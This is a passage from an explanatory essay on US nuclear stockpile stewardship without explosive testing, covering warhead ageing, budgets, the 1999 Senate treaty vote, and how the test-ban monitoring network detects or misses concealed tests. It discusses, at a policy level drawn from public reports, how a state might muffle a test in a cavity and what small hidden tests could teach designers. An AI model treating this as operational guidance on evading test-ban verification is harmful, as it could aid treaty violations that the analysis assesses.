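Better experiments can reduce *U*, and engineers can often raise *M* without changing the nuclear design. Most practical options involve the boost gas, a mixture of deuterium and tritium that the weapon injects into the pit. The gas fuses as the primary explodes, and its neutrons cause many more fissions. Tritium decays by about 5 percent a year, so crews already replace the gas periodically, and replacing it more often keeps the expected yield higher. If this added 6 units to *M* for the ageing warhead above, the ratio would rise from 1.6 to 2.2. Past tests had confirmed that such changes work in the relevant weapons, and the Academy urged the government to make them whether or not it accepted a test ban.

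The National Research Council lists an adequate ratio of margin to uncertainty among the requirements for a reliable stockpile. The choice of an adequate ratio is a judgement, and *U* includes only the errors that somebody has thought of, a weakness that no threshold can fix. In the testing era, an unexpectedly weak explosion could reveal an error that nobody had considered. Laboratory experiments can still surprise designers about materials and parts, but no experiment now tests the complete sequence.

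### Repairs and the annual report

The gas systems, the power sources and the neutron generators that help to start the chain reaction have limited lives, so crews replace them on a schedule. Larger programmes refurbish a whole warhead type at once. NNSA replaced the arming and firing system and the chemical explosive in the W88, a submarine missile warhead. It refurbished both nuclear and non-nuclear components for the B61-12 bomb and reused old ones where it could.

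The pit is the hardest part to replace. The United States made pits in quantity at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado until 1989. Los Alamos then produced 31 between 2007 and 2011 (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*). So for most of the moratorium, the country could not have replaced one type of pit in any number if inspectors had found a serious fault in it. The National Research Council pointed out in 2012 that the six safeguards Clinton attached to the test ban did not cover production.

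At the end of each year's work, the directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, each formally assess the stockpile. Their assessments go through the secretaries of energy and defence to the president and Congress. If an urgent problem seemed to require a nuclear test, officials would notify the president without waiting for the annual report.

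### Evidence that the weapons still work

The Academy concluded in 2002 that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons under a test ban if it funded the work and kept it properly focused. The committee argued that this confidence had a stronger technical basis than when testing stopped in 1992, because knowledge and tools had improved faster than the weapons had aged. It also reviewed a list of stockpile faults that one side in a 1980s dispute had said required nuclear tests to fix. Almost all of them either had not required a test or came from inadequate testing during development. The failures had all appeared within three years of a weapon's entry into the stockpile, and every weapon in the stockpile in 2002 was much older than that.

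Ten years later the National Research Council found that the technical capabilities were better than the first committee had expected. By then, scientists in the stewardship program had found and resolved significant problems, and refurbishment had proceeded satisfactorily without nuclear explosions. The council's confidence was again conditional, this time on sufficient resources and a national commitment to the work.

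Plutonium has been the most closely watched source of trouble. Only about one plutonium atom in 700 decays in fifty years, but each decay knocks many neighbouring atoms out of place and leaves helium in the metal. Some of this damage heals as atoms move back. According to Liang, JASON concluded in 2006 that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. Since 2010, however, researchers have begun to see some effects of ageing in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. In 2019 JASON called on the government to re-establish pit production "expeditiously".

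JASON's latest review, from March 2026, found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not call current performance into question. The panel defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin, so the lifetime differs from one weapon to another. NNSA is due to deliver new estimates of margin and uncertainty by pit age for every type by 2030. Until then, the evidence supports confidence in today's weapons more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of how long their pits will last. NNSA published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot see how much margin each weapon has left.

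The annual judgements have also been consistent. In 2025 NNSA told Congress that the stockpile "remains safe, secure, reliable, and effective", and its previous administrator said in August 2024 that there were no technical reasons to test. NNSA is assessing its own work, with large budgets at stake. However, the laboratories that have certified the weapons without testing opposed Clinton's decision to extend the moratorium in 1993, and independent reviews have reached conclusions similar to NNSA's. All of these conclusions rely on expert judgement, because the United States has not exploded a warhead since September 1992.

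### Small changes and lost experience

The more serious technical doubt concerns repairs. A factory may no longer be able to buy the original adhesive, or safety rules may forbid the original solvent. Each substitution may be harmless on its own, but together they could make a warhead noticeably different from the one designers tested. In the invented example above, a change that reduces the yield by one unit lowers the ratio by only 0.125, but ten such changes would halve the margin and lower the ratio from 2.5 to 1.25. Real effects might not simply add up, and the Academy accepted that age-related defects could combine in ways that are hard to predict.

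The Academy recommended that engineers document the original specifications, avoid unnecessary changes, and keep a record that lets reviewers consider the changes together. It expected that changes would take decades to add up to a harmful effect, if they ever did, because the nuclear components are robust and seldom need changing. That argument was reasonable in 2002, but decades have now passed, and modernisation brings more changes. The W80-4 warhead, for example, will be the first in the stockpile with 3D-printed metal and polymer parts.

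Expertise is harder to preserve than specifications. A physicist who was 30 at the time of the last American test is now 64. The Academy expected experts who had never taken part in a test to take over gradually. It did not consider this a fundamental problem, because they would inherit the archive and have much better instruments and computers. It thought the lack of new weapons to design was a bigger obstacle to recruitment than the lack of tests. But it insisted that confidence had always rested on the judgement of experienced staff, who had to decide, for instance, how much a part could vary before the variation mattered. Their successors can check such judgements against data from past explosions but cannot run a new test.

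NNSA may not know how many such people it will need. GAO found that the agency had asked its sites to estimate their scientific staffing needs for the next twenty years, considered the estimates unreliable, and had no plans to analyse them further. NNSA has since outlined steps to analyse them.

### The other nuclear powers

Much less is public about how Britain, France, Russia and China maintain their warheads. The National Research Council judged in 2012 that all four had maintained their weapons without explosive tests and could probably modify them within the range of designs they had already tested. Britain's programme is closely tied to the American one. Britain used the Nevada site for tests, though the 1992 moratorium cancelled a joint one, and it now works with NNSA on simulation and engineering under a long-standing defence agreement.

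Russia and China also continue weapons research at their old test sites, and the Pentagon says China is expanding its capacity to develop and produce warheads. Both countries have fewer past tests to draw on than the United States and, according to an analyst cited by the Congressional Research Service, much weaker computing tools. The analyst therefore expects that they would gain more from a general return to testing than the United States would. These differences also make American experience an uncertain guide to how well stewardship works elsewhere.

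### Why stewardship was possible

The United States stopped testing at a convenient time, because by the early 1980s its designs were approaching physical limits and weapons scientists already understood the underlying physics well. A warhead's explosion is extremely complicated, and the ageing research shows that scientists still have things to learn about plutonium. But most of the open questions are about how known materials behave under known conditions, and laboratories can divide many of them into smaller problems that are safe to study.

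The second advantage was an archive of more than a thousand full tests that had shown designers which calculations to trust. The tests had also shown that no weapon in the stockpile operated close to catastrophic failure, so small errors and slight ageing were tolerable. A country that had stopped after a handful of explosions could have bought the same computers and lasers, but it would have had far less test data to check their results against.

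Finally, the designs stayed almost fixed. The Academy's favourable verdict explicitly assumed that the stockpile would not need new nuclear designs that required testing. It did not believe that stewardship could certify such designs with the confidence people had in the old ones, however well the new facilities performed. NNSA's plans still keep within this limit. The agency plans to base all the key nuclear components of its next submarine warhead, the W93, on designs already deployed or previously tested. But its priorities are moving towards production. Its head, Williams (2026), told Congress in April that NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization".

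## What stewardship cost, and whether it also improves weapons

The American weapons laboratories opposed a longer testing moratorium in 1993, but two years later they accepted a permanent ban at zero yield. When Clinton announced the decision, he said the laboratory directors and the energy secretary had assured him that they could maintain the arsenal without testing. He also promised to work with Congress to support stewardship "over the next decade and beyond".

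Clinton set six conditions, known as safeguards, for joining the treaty. Besides stewardship and readiness to withdraw if a key warhead failed certification, they committed the government to maintaining modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists and to staying able to resume testing, according to International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, a State Department fact sheet. They also called for better monitoring of the ban and better intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes.

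Joseph Biden, then a senator, said in 1999 that these conditions had been critical to the administration's decision to seek zero yield. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification "with the safeguards package".

The withdrawal safeguard relied on the annual assessment of the stockpile and on a treaty clause that lets a state leave when its supreme national interests are at stake. Senator Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, therefore called it "almost a year to year treaty". The director of Los Alamos considered the safeguard essential, while Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, doubted that a president would ever use it. The safeguard reassured Americans but gave other countries less assurance, because they would be relying on a promise that the United States reconsidered every year.

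### The budget

In 1999 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators that the laboratories would have $45 billion over ten years for stewardship. The table compares that promise with later budgets for all of NNSA's weapons work. The recent figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

| Fiscal years | Total | Average per year |
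|---|---|---|
| Ten years, promised in 1999 | $45 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 1996 to 2008, appropriated | $68.9 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 2016, enacted | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 2026, enacted | $20.4 billion, plus most of a one-off $3.9 billion | about $24 billion |
| 2027, requested | $27.4 billion | $27.4 billion |

These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so the latest request is about three times the promised annual sum in real terms. From 1996 to 2008 Congress gave the programme slightly more on average than presidents requested, but in 2009 a congressional commission complained that recent funding for the safeguards had been inadequate.

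Research accounts for only part of the recent growth. About half of the increase requested for 2027 would go to modernising production, including new plants for plutonium and uranium parts. The request for research, technology and engineering is $4.6 billion, about the same as the annual sum Albright promised for the whole programme, without adjusting for inflation. According to GAO, NNSA now has its largest workload since the Cold War, in a two-decade effort costing $200 billion.

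### The Senate vote of October 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up and called it "scarcely more than a sham" as a non-proliferation measure. Democrats spent the summer of 1999 pressing for a vote. On 30 September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, proposed a timetable, and the Senate agreed to a modified version. Hearings began five days later.

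Supporters soon realised they were far short of the two-thirds majority they needed. Many senators on both sides wanted a delay, but the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent and several members refused to change it, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for, 51 against and one senator voting "present".

Doubts about stewardship were prominent in the debate. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, who had all held senior national security posts, wrote that the programme was "not sufficiently mature" for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. Senator Olympia Snowe said it would take years or decades to learn whether some of its methods were reliable. Senator John Warner thought there was reasonable doubt about a matter that should be beyond reasonable doubt. Six former defence secretaries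 warned that after thirty years without tests, the country would depend on people who had never designed or tested a weapon.

These were fair objections in 1999, because the programme was about six years old and its most important machines were unfinished. The evidence since then is stronger against Snowe's and Scowcroft's objections than against those of the former defence secretaries. But senators also disagreed about whether the United States could detect cheating and whether the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, so concerns about reliability alone cannot explain the treaty's defeat.

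The safeguards were hardly controversial. Helms said he had no problem with them, and the Senate unanimously added them to the resolution of approval the day before it voted the treaty down. If the treaty had passed, they would have bound later presidents. Even without a treaty in force, the United States kept its moratorium and Congress kept paying for stewardship, so the laboratories got what they had been promised.

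### The charge that laboratory work defeats the ban

American sceptics thought laboratory work was too weak to replace testing, but India feared it would produce new kinds of weapons. In August 1996 India's ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, said that subcritical tests, advanced simulation and military uses of laser fusion would lead to "fourth generation nuclear weapons", according to the UN Information Service's *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996). The term loosely describes hypothetical weapons based on new physics, such as a fusion bomb that needs no fission explosion to start it. India wanted to delete the word "explosion" from the ban so that it would also cover laboratory tests and computer simulation, according to Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT*.

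RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the treaty only to keep its own nuclear option open. There was some evidence for this. In 1994 Indian diplomats had asked for zero yield and had not tried to ban subcritical experiments. India also objected that the treaty set no timetable for disarmament and could not enter into force without India's ratification. Less than two years later, India tested nuclear weapons. Still, India's motives do not affect whether simulation and lasers could improve weapons. Pakistan's ambassador, who attacked India in the same session, also wanted a broader ban, though he expected the treaty to help constrain new types of weapon.

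American critics of stewardship made a similar charge in the 1990s, especially about simulation and the planned National Ignition Facility. They argued that a simulation able to predict how a corroded part will affect an explosion can also predict the effect of a redesigned part, and that a laser that produces data for checking the simulation helps with both predictions.

Garwin, a weapons physicist who defended the treaty, conceded much of this in 1997. He wrote that only a portion of the ignition facility was directly tied to stockpile stewardship, and that much of that portion was for preserving expertise and developing capabilities that would be useful if the test ban collapsed. More generally, a large part of stewardship was meant to preserve the ability to design, test, manufacture and certify new weapons in that event. Keeping designers in practice was an openly declared part of the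 bargain, since the official safeguards listed "continued progress in nuclear technology" among the aims for the laboratories.

A narrower exemption was possible under what Garwin calls custodianship. Technicians would replace critical parts on a fixed schedule, even if no one had found a fault, and managers would forbid changes to the parts that nobody could test. Garwin thought that this might cost less than research-based stewardship, and that all five nuclear powers could maintain their arsenals by some mix of the two. Custodianship would have given designers much less to do, so it would have contributed less to new weapons. But it would have required a working pit factory, which the United States had lacked since 1989, and it would have done little to attract the scientists whom the safeguards were supposed to keep.

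### What the nuclear powers have built since testing stopped

The record supports part of the charge. The United States has given its weapons new military uses without nuclear testing. In 1997 it introduced a bomb whose strengthened case lets it burrow into the ground before exploding. Around 2020 it deployed a low-yield submarine warhead, and it has since begun work on the B61-13, a high-yield bomb. All three are modifications of older weapons.

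The Reliable Replacement Warhead programme, which Congress first funded for fiscal 2005, went further by designing a new warhead. Its first design, the WR1, was meant to replace some of the W76 warheads on submarine missiles and have roughly the same yield. Designers gave it larger margins than the old warheads because they were not bound by some technical choices made decades earlier. Livermore argued that it could show the design would work because very similar components had already gone through nuclear tests.

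Other experts doubted it. Robert Peurifoy, a former vice president of Sandia, asked whether the Pentagon was "really willing to replace tested devices with untested devices". Steven Fetter of the University of Maryland expected early defects, as in most new warheads, and said nobody could tell whether they would be worse than the effects of age on the old warheads. Congress removed the programme's money for fiscal 2008, so the laboratories never had to prove that they could certify the design. Yet even the design's advocates relied on its closeness to earlier tests, which suggests that they accepted a limit on what simulation alone could prove.

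The French government did not think it could guarantee identical replacements for ageing warheads without testing, so it planned new ones around a "robust warhead" concept that it had validated in its final series of tests before the ban. The National Research Council quotes a 2008 French defence paper that describes this plan. France could introduce a new warhead under the ban because it had already tested the concept.

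The council also found that Russia and China had modernised their arsenals under the moratorium, though most of the changes it describes are to missiles and submarines. In 2009 a congressional commission mentioned new Russian warhead designs. Outsiders can't easily tell how far these designs departed from tested ones.

American nuclear weapons ambitions are growing again, and NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agency's 2027 request includes $499 million for designing and prototyping advanced weapons, up from $305 million for the offices that did this work before. Liang also found hints of three new designs, one of them probably a bomb for attacking bunkers, in a separate $100 million budget line. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would authorise up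 to two new or modified nuclear weapons. But the budget request contains no line for nuclear testing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026). The government apparently expects to develop whatever weapons it decides to build without explosive tests.

### The limit on untested designs

Garwin's reply to the critics depends on the difference between designing a weapon, which the treaty permits, and being confident that it will work. The United States typically used about six nuclear tests to develop each new model, and France reportedly used about 22. Without testing, a state could make modest changes within its experience, perhaps improving a warhead's yield for its weight, but it wouldn't have full confidence in a new two-stage weapon. It could not develop a radically different weapon, such as the X-ray laser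 powered by a nuclear explosion that American laboratories worked on in the 1980s. The National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council agree that a country's past testing limits which new designs it can trust.

Garwin also explained why stewardship needs bigger computers than the original designers had. A simulation of a perfectly spherical weapon might need 1,000 points along a line from its centre. A weapon shaped like an American football is symmetrical about only one axis, and may need 1,000 points in each of two directions, or a million in all. Corrosion or a warped part can destroy that symmetry, and a full simulation in three dimensions would then need a billion points. Designers would gain little from such an irregular shape, but maintenance staff have to deal with corrosion wherever it occurs. This is a good answer to the suspicion that only a weapon designer would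 want such a powerful computer, although a designer can use it too.

He was more dismissive of laser-triggered fusion weapons. A fusion pellet might release as much energy as ten tons of TNT, but the laser needed to ignite it would be the size of a football field. If someone found a way to replace the laser with a compact device that compressed kilograms of plutonium, the treaty would ban the resulting explosion, because the American exemption for contained reactions covers only pellets a few millimetres across. Thirty years after Ghose's warning, no state is known to have deployed a fourth-generation weapon.

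The treaty's American opponents supplied some of the best evidence for the limit when they complained that, without tests, laboratories might not be able to supply the new weapons they wanted. The Congressional Research Service cites a Pentagon advisory panel's list of weapons that might require testing: bunker-busting warheads that do less damage to the surroundings, warheads that neutralise chemical or biological agents, and warheads that leave less radiation behind. India had the opposite fear, that the laboratories' work would make the ban meaningless.

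The limit also blocks some safety improvements, even though the exemption was meant to keep weapons safe. In 1997 the director of Los Alamos, Siegfried Hecker, told Congress that the ban would rule out some of the safety changes the laboratories had considered around 1990. Robert Barker, a former Pentagon official, said in 1999 that only three of the nine weapon types due to stay in service had all three of the most modern safety features. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had argued for improvements in 1990, replied that the Pentagon had shown no interest in paying for them, and that retiring weapons and handling them more safely had since dealt with some of the problems. Drell's points make the loss to safety smaller, but they don't eliminate it.

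Both sides accept that the treaty lets states make modest improvements, and that tests would let them make larger ones with more confidence. They disagree about how much the modest improvements matter. India wanted the treaty to stop the qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons, and by that standard it failed. Garwin judged it by whether it would prevent radically new weapons that a government could trust, and so far there is no public evidence that it has failed to do so. His forecast about American restraint has held up less well. In 1997 he thought it most unlikely that the United States would try to replace its tested weapons with substantially new designs, but the WR1 and current plans show strong interest in new warheads, even if their designers stay close to tested components.

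### Why other governments tolerated the benefit

The exemption always had some benefit for weapons. The other nuclear powers tolerated this, I infer from their conduct, because past tests limited how large the benefit could be and because each of them could use the exemption too.

Russia planned its own simulations and laboratory experiments, and France was building a large fusion laser, the Laser Mégajoule. Britain and France later agreed to share an X-ray facility for testing weapon components.

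The exemption for stewardship never benefited all countries equally. Russian officials knew they lagged behind the Americans in money and equipment, and feared they could not afford to keep up if the United States used stewardship to advance weapons research, according to the Acronym Institute. They accepted the arrangement anyway. Most countries without nuclear weapons gained nothing from the exemption, but they had already renounced such weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave up little more by signing the test ban.

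India had kept its nuclear option open but had carried out only one test, in 1974, so it had almost no data to check a simulation against. The permitted work would have helped India far less than it helped the five established powers, and India refused to sign. Pakistan had even less test experience and was prepared to endorse the text in 1996, but it has not signed either.

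## What monitoring can detect and what a hidden test would gain

The United States, Russia and China all carry out experiments at their old test sites, and each must judge from a distance whether the others are complying with the ban. Much of the evidence they share comes from the International Monitoring System, the treaty's worldwide network of sensors, which already operates provisionally. The network can detect quite small nuclear explosions, but it cannot confirm that a country is keeping to zero yield. How much that matters depends on what a state could learn from tests too small to detect.

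### Four kinds of station

Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, says in Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026) that the complete monitoring system will have 337 facilities. The National Research Council lists 321 stations of four kinds, and the other 16 facilities are laboratories.

The network includes 170 seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground. They matter most because every known nuclear test since 1980 has taken place underground. Fifty of them send data to Vienna continuously, and analysts use the other 120 for more detail once those fifty have detected something. Analysts locate the source of a wave by comparing when it reached different stations. A source more than about 10 kilometres deep is unlikely to have been an explosion.

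For shallower events, the analysts look at the mix of waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so it mainly produces waves that squeeze and stretch the ground along their direction of travel. An earthquake produces more sideways shaking and stronger waves along the surface. The analysts have to sort through about 21 events above magnitude 4 every day, and the number rises roughly tenfold for each one-point drop in magnitude.

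Eighty stations sample the air for radioactive particles. Half are also designed to measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can reveal a nuclear explosion. This helps because a seismic signal can show that an explosion happened without showing that it was nuclear. But stations can only collect radioactive material that escapes, and a well-contained test may release very little.

The other two networks make it hard to hide a test at sea or in the air. Eleven stations monitor underwater sound. According to the National Research Council, they can detect explosions of 10 tons or less anywhere in the oceans, and of less than one ton in most places. Sixty infrasound stations record sound too low for people to hear, which travels great distances from explosions in the atmosphere. Underground explosions also shake the air above them, so infrasound can help analysts interpret a seismic signal.

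The CTBTO collects and distributes the data, but governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test. Some governments also have their own equipment. The American system is more sensitive than the international one and includes satellites, but much of its data is secret and therefore hard to use in a public dispute. The international data give everyone a common starting point.

### The detection threshold

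The usual detection threshold is the size of event that a network has a 90 percent chance of detecting at enough stations to locate it. The National Research Council put the monitoring system's threshold at magnitude 3.4 in Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, and at 3.8 elsewhere. To convert magnitude into yield, seismologists use a formula fitted to past tests in places where the rock carries waves well:

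magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.45, while a ten-kiloton test has a magnitude of 5.2.

The factor of 0.75 is there because testers buried larger devices deeper. It is less suitable for very small tests, so below magnitude 4 the council replaces it with 1. At the threshold of 3.4, this gives

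log₁₀ *Y* = 3.4 − 4.45 = −1.05,

or a yield of about 0.09 kilotons (90 tons). The threshold of 3.8 corresponds to about 220 tons. So does a threshold of 3.4 in places where the rock weakens the waves, such as Iran. A later analysis of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), also uses a factor of 1 but raises the constant to 4.55, which would lower the 90-ton figure to about 70 tons.

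Monitoring is much better near a few places of interest. Where there are seismometers within about 1,600 kilometres, the detection threshold falls to about 20 tons. At Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, it is between 5 and 15 tons, thanks to cooperation between the United States and Norway. All these figures describe the networks of 2007 to 2010, when the international system was still incomplete. The council thought that better methods and more stations could make the networks up to three times as sensitive, so today's thresholds are probably lower.

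A state planning to cheat would want a much better than 10 percent chance of escaping. To have a 90 percent chance, it would have to cut the yield by about a factor of three, to roughly 35 tons where the normal threshold is 90. Repeated tests add to the risk. If each test has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, the chance that all six tests in a typical American development series would escape is

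0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

A state could try to hide a larger test by exploding the device in a big underground chamber, a method called decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device is packed tightly against the rock, which cracks and deforms and carries strong waves away. If the chamber is large enough, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside, and the rock only flexes. Distant seismometers then record a weaker signal, reduced by a ratio called the decoupling factor.

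The largest factor on record is 70. The United States measured it in 1966, when it exploded a 380-ton device in a salt cavity and the seismic waves looked like those from an ordinary test of about 5.4 tons. If the same factor applied to a one-kiloton test, its apparent yield would be 1/70 of a kiloton. The formula for larger tests gives

4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(1/70) ≈ 3.1.

With the council's factor of 1 for small signals, the result is about magnitude 2.6. Either signal would fall below the global detection threshold of 3.4. However, a good regional network has a 90 percent chance of detecting an event of magnitude 2.8 and a 10 percent chance at magnitude 2.2, so it might detect even the weaker signal.

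A cheating state probably could not muffle a one-kiloton explosion by a factor of 70. The American test was smaller, and it used a cavity left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion, which monitors would easily have noticed. The Soviet Union carried out a larger muffled test in 1976, also in a cavity made by a nuclear explosion, and larger explosions of this kind appear to have achieved factors of only 10 to 20. No one has attempted a muffled nuclear explosion in hard rock. Chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons suggest a factor of 20 to 40 there, but the theory is poor, and calculations have overestimated the muffling by a factor of 1.8 to 4.

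The work would also be hard to conceal. The chamber's volume must grow in proportion to the yield, and a larger explosion must be deeper underground to contain the gas. Radioactive gas could leak through cracks in hard rock. Salt is easier to hollow out with water, but suitable salt formations are rare, and most of the former Soviet ones are now in Kazakhstan. The council expected intelligence agencies to notice the work. Muffling is also less effective against the high-frequency waves that nearby stations record.

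A state could instead hide a test among the blasts at a mine. But mines set off their charges in a rapid sequence, so a single large explosion would look suspicious. The council thought this method impractical for yields above 10 to 50 tons.

It concluded that muffling becomes steadily less credible above one kiloton. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to resume testing, disagrees. In *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (2025), he argues that a state could hide tests of one to ten kilotons by muffling them and by using salt mines in regions with many earthquakes. The lower end of that range is conceivable. Muffling by a factor of 20, the most that the evidence supports for larger explosions, would make a one-kiloton test look like 50 tons, which might escape the global network. A ten-kiloton test would look like 500 tons, well above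 the threshold even where the rock weakens the waves.

### Why monitoring cannot verify zero

Hydronuclear tests, which go slightly past criticality, are a different problem because they need no cavity. By one common definition, a hydronuclear test releases less nuclear energy than the chemical explosives that set it off. A seismometer would therefore mostly record the chemical explosion, and a permitted subcritical experiment can use the same explosives. If the test is contained in a strong steel vessel, the National Research Council expects remote monitors to detect nothing. It adds that such a test might be hard to distinguish from a subcritical one even with permanent sensors nearby.

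More sensitive seismometers would not help much. By the council's formula, an ordinary underground explosion of one ton has a magnitude of about 1.5. If the tenfold rule for the number of events holds down to that size, several thousand events that large would occur every day. Analysts who picked out the explosion would still have to prove that it was nuclear.

American officials faced this problem in October 2023, when one of their own experiments came into question. NNSA exploded 16 tons of chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. It notified the CTBTO in advance, and the monitoring system's seismic stations detected a very small explosion. Kimball, who later visited the tunnel, reports that two days after the explosion the deputy speaker of Russia's upper house called for an international assessment of whether the experiment complied with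 the treaty. Russia's deputy foreign minister was less concerned and said that if the explosion was chemical, it broke no rules. But the seismic data alone could not confirm the American account with high confidence.

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such doubts. Any member may request one, using data from the monitoring system or its own intelligence, and if the treaty organisation's Executive Council approves, inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. These inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force, so a government that suspects a test today has to rely on the other country's goodwill.

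Even if the treaty entered into force, inspections could miss very small tests. The National Research Council judged that an inspection would probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons, if monitors had located it well and nobody obstructed the inspectors. A contained test with a yield of a few kilograms is far below that level and might leave no signal on which to base an inspection request, so inspections would mainly deter larger tests.

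### What a cheating state could learn

In 2012 the National Research Council assessed what test yields a state might hide and what it could learn from tests of that size. The table summarizes its findings.

| Yield | Chance of concealment | What tests could help a state do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Likely to remain undetected | Gain experience, if it has tested little; check weapon safety and some stockpile questions, if it has tested a lot |
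| 1 to 100 tons | May escape, depending strongly on location | Check weapon safety, improve simple fission designs and develop some very low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Likely to fail without muffling; better with it | Improve designs, check some simulations and fully test compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely | Begin work on boosted weapons and fully test some low-yield thermonuclear ones |
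| Above 10 kilotons | None | Fully develop boosted and thermonuclear weapons, including new strategic types |

The tests that are easiest to hide are also the least useful. A state with enough plutonium or uranium can build a simple fission weapon without a nuclear test, so even perfect monitoring could not prevent that. The council thought, however, that Russia or China would need several multi-kiloton tests before it could trust a new strategic weapon outside its past experience, and such a series would probably be detected. This relationship lets the ban tolerate some undetectable cheating. An AI ban could do the same only if the secret projects that were hardest to find were also the least dangerous.

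The council could not identify any significant advantage from tests below one ton. Leaders of the American weapons laboratories told it that even if they were allowed to do hydronuclear experiments, they would rather spend the money on simulation and other stewardship work. This is good evidence about American needs but weaker evidence about Russia. The United States used hydronuclear experiments to solve safety problems, while the Soviet Union carried out about 90 as part of weapons development. The council accepted that such experiments could help Russia maintain or modernise its stockpile, but doubted that they could produce new strategic capabilities.

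Paul Robinson, then director of Sandia, was much more worried about small tests. He told the Senate in 1999 that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. Robinson gave no figure for that limit, but Schneider, who quotes him, adds one from the 1995 JASON study, according to which tests of up to 500 tons would let designers examine how the boost gas ignites and begins to burn. This step is critical to reaching the primary's full yield, and Schneider warns that a weapon that fails at it may be a dud.

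This is compatible with the panel's view that such tests would add little to confidence in American warheads. The United States had already successfully tested its boosted weapons at full yield, so it had little to learn from a partial test, but a designer with an untested warhead might learn a good deal.

Whether a state could hide a 500-ton test depends on where it tested. Without muffling, the explosion would be more than five times the 90-ton threshold. A hard-rock cavity that muffled the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 would make it look like 12 to 25 tons. The global network would probably miss that, but a good regional network would have a fair chance of detecting it. The National Research Council estimated that the most a state could hide at Novaya Zemlya with 90 percent confidence, even with muffling, is about 200 tons. Robinson's concern is reasonable if a state is willing to dig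 a large chamber away from its usual test site and trust a method that nobody has tried with a nuclear device in hard rock.

Schneider also argues that much smaller tests matter. He quotes the judgment in the National Academy of Sciences' 2002 study that Russia could develop a ten-ton weapon using only tests in the kilogram range. The 2012 committee did not dispute that low-yield battlefield weapons could appear without warning. It thought that Russia could almost certainly build them from past designs without new tests, and that the United States already had, or could produce, weapons to match them.

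The two sides are partly answering different questions. The council asks whether hidden tests would force the United States to resume its own, and it concluded that they would not in any case it considered. Schneider asks whether Russia and China would become more confident in their weapons than the United States is in its own. The council's question is the right one for deciding whether to resume testing. But a state could gain from cheating even if nobody needed to test in response, and a rival that had kept strictly to zero yield would have reason to resent it.

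### Attempts to close the gap

On 30 September 2026 NNSA set off more chemical explosives in the same Nevada tunnel, this time mainly to improve the detection of muffled explosions. The US government says China carried out a test of this type at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. According to NNSA (2026), researchers measured ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and the movement of tracer gases, and will use the data to check their models and improve detection software. NNSA announced no findings that day.

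The National Research Council had recommended this kind of research in 2012, and better models could narrow the wide range of estimates for muffling. But chemical explosives release their energy much less densely than a nuclear device does, so the results may not transfer exactly. The results will also help little in detecting a hydronuclear test in a steel vessel, which gives off hardly any signal.

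The CTBTO rehearsed an inspection in Namibia's Erongo region from 10 October to 20 November 2026, its third large field exercise of this kind after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the organisers brought in about 150 tonnes of equipment. Some 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. Separate groups played the inspectors, the government under inspection, and the states that had requested it.

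The organisers used no nuclear material. They planted evidence for the inspectors to find in an area of about 900 square kilometres, close to the treaty's limit (Hartman, 2026, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*). No public evaluation of the exercise seems to have appeared by early December. The practice is useful because the National Research Council found in 2012 that the organisation's ability to inspect lagged behind its monitoring network.

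Direct measurements at the test sites would come closest to verifying zero yield. Marvin Adams of NNSA favoured measuring neutrons and gamma rays during the experiment, one of two methods physicists have suggested. In a subcritical experiment, these emissions fall away very quickly because no chain reaction sustains them. The measurements would directly check compliance with the zero-yield rule, but an observer's instruments would have to be at the site at the time.

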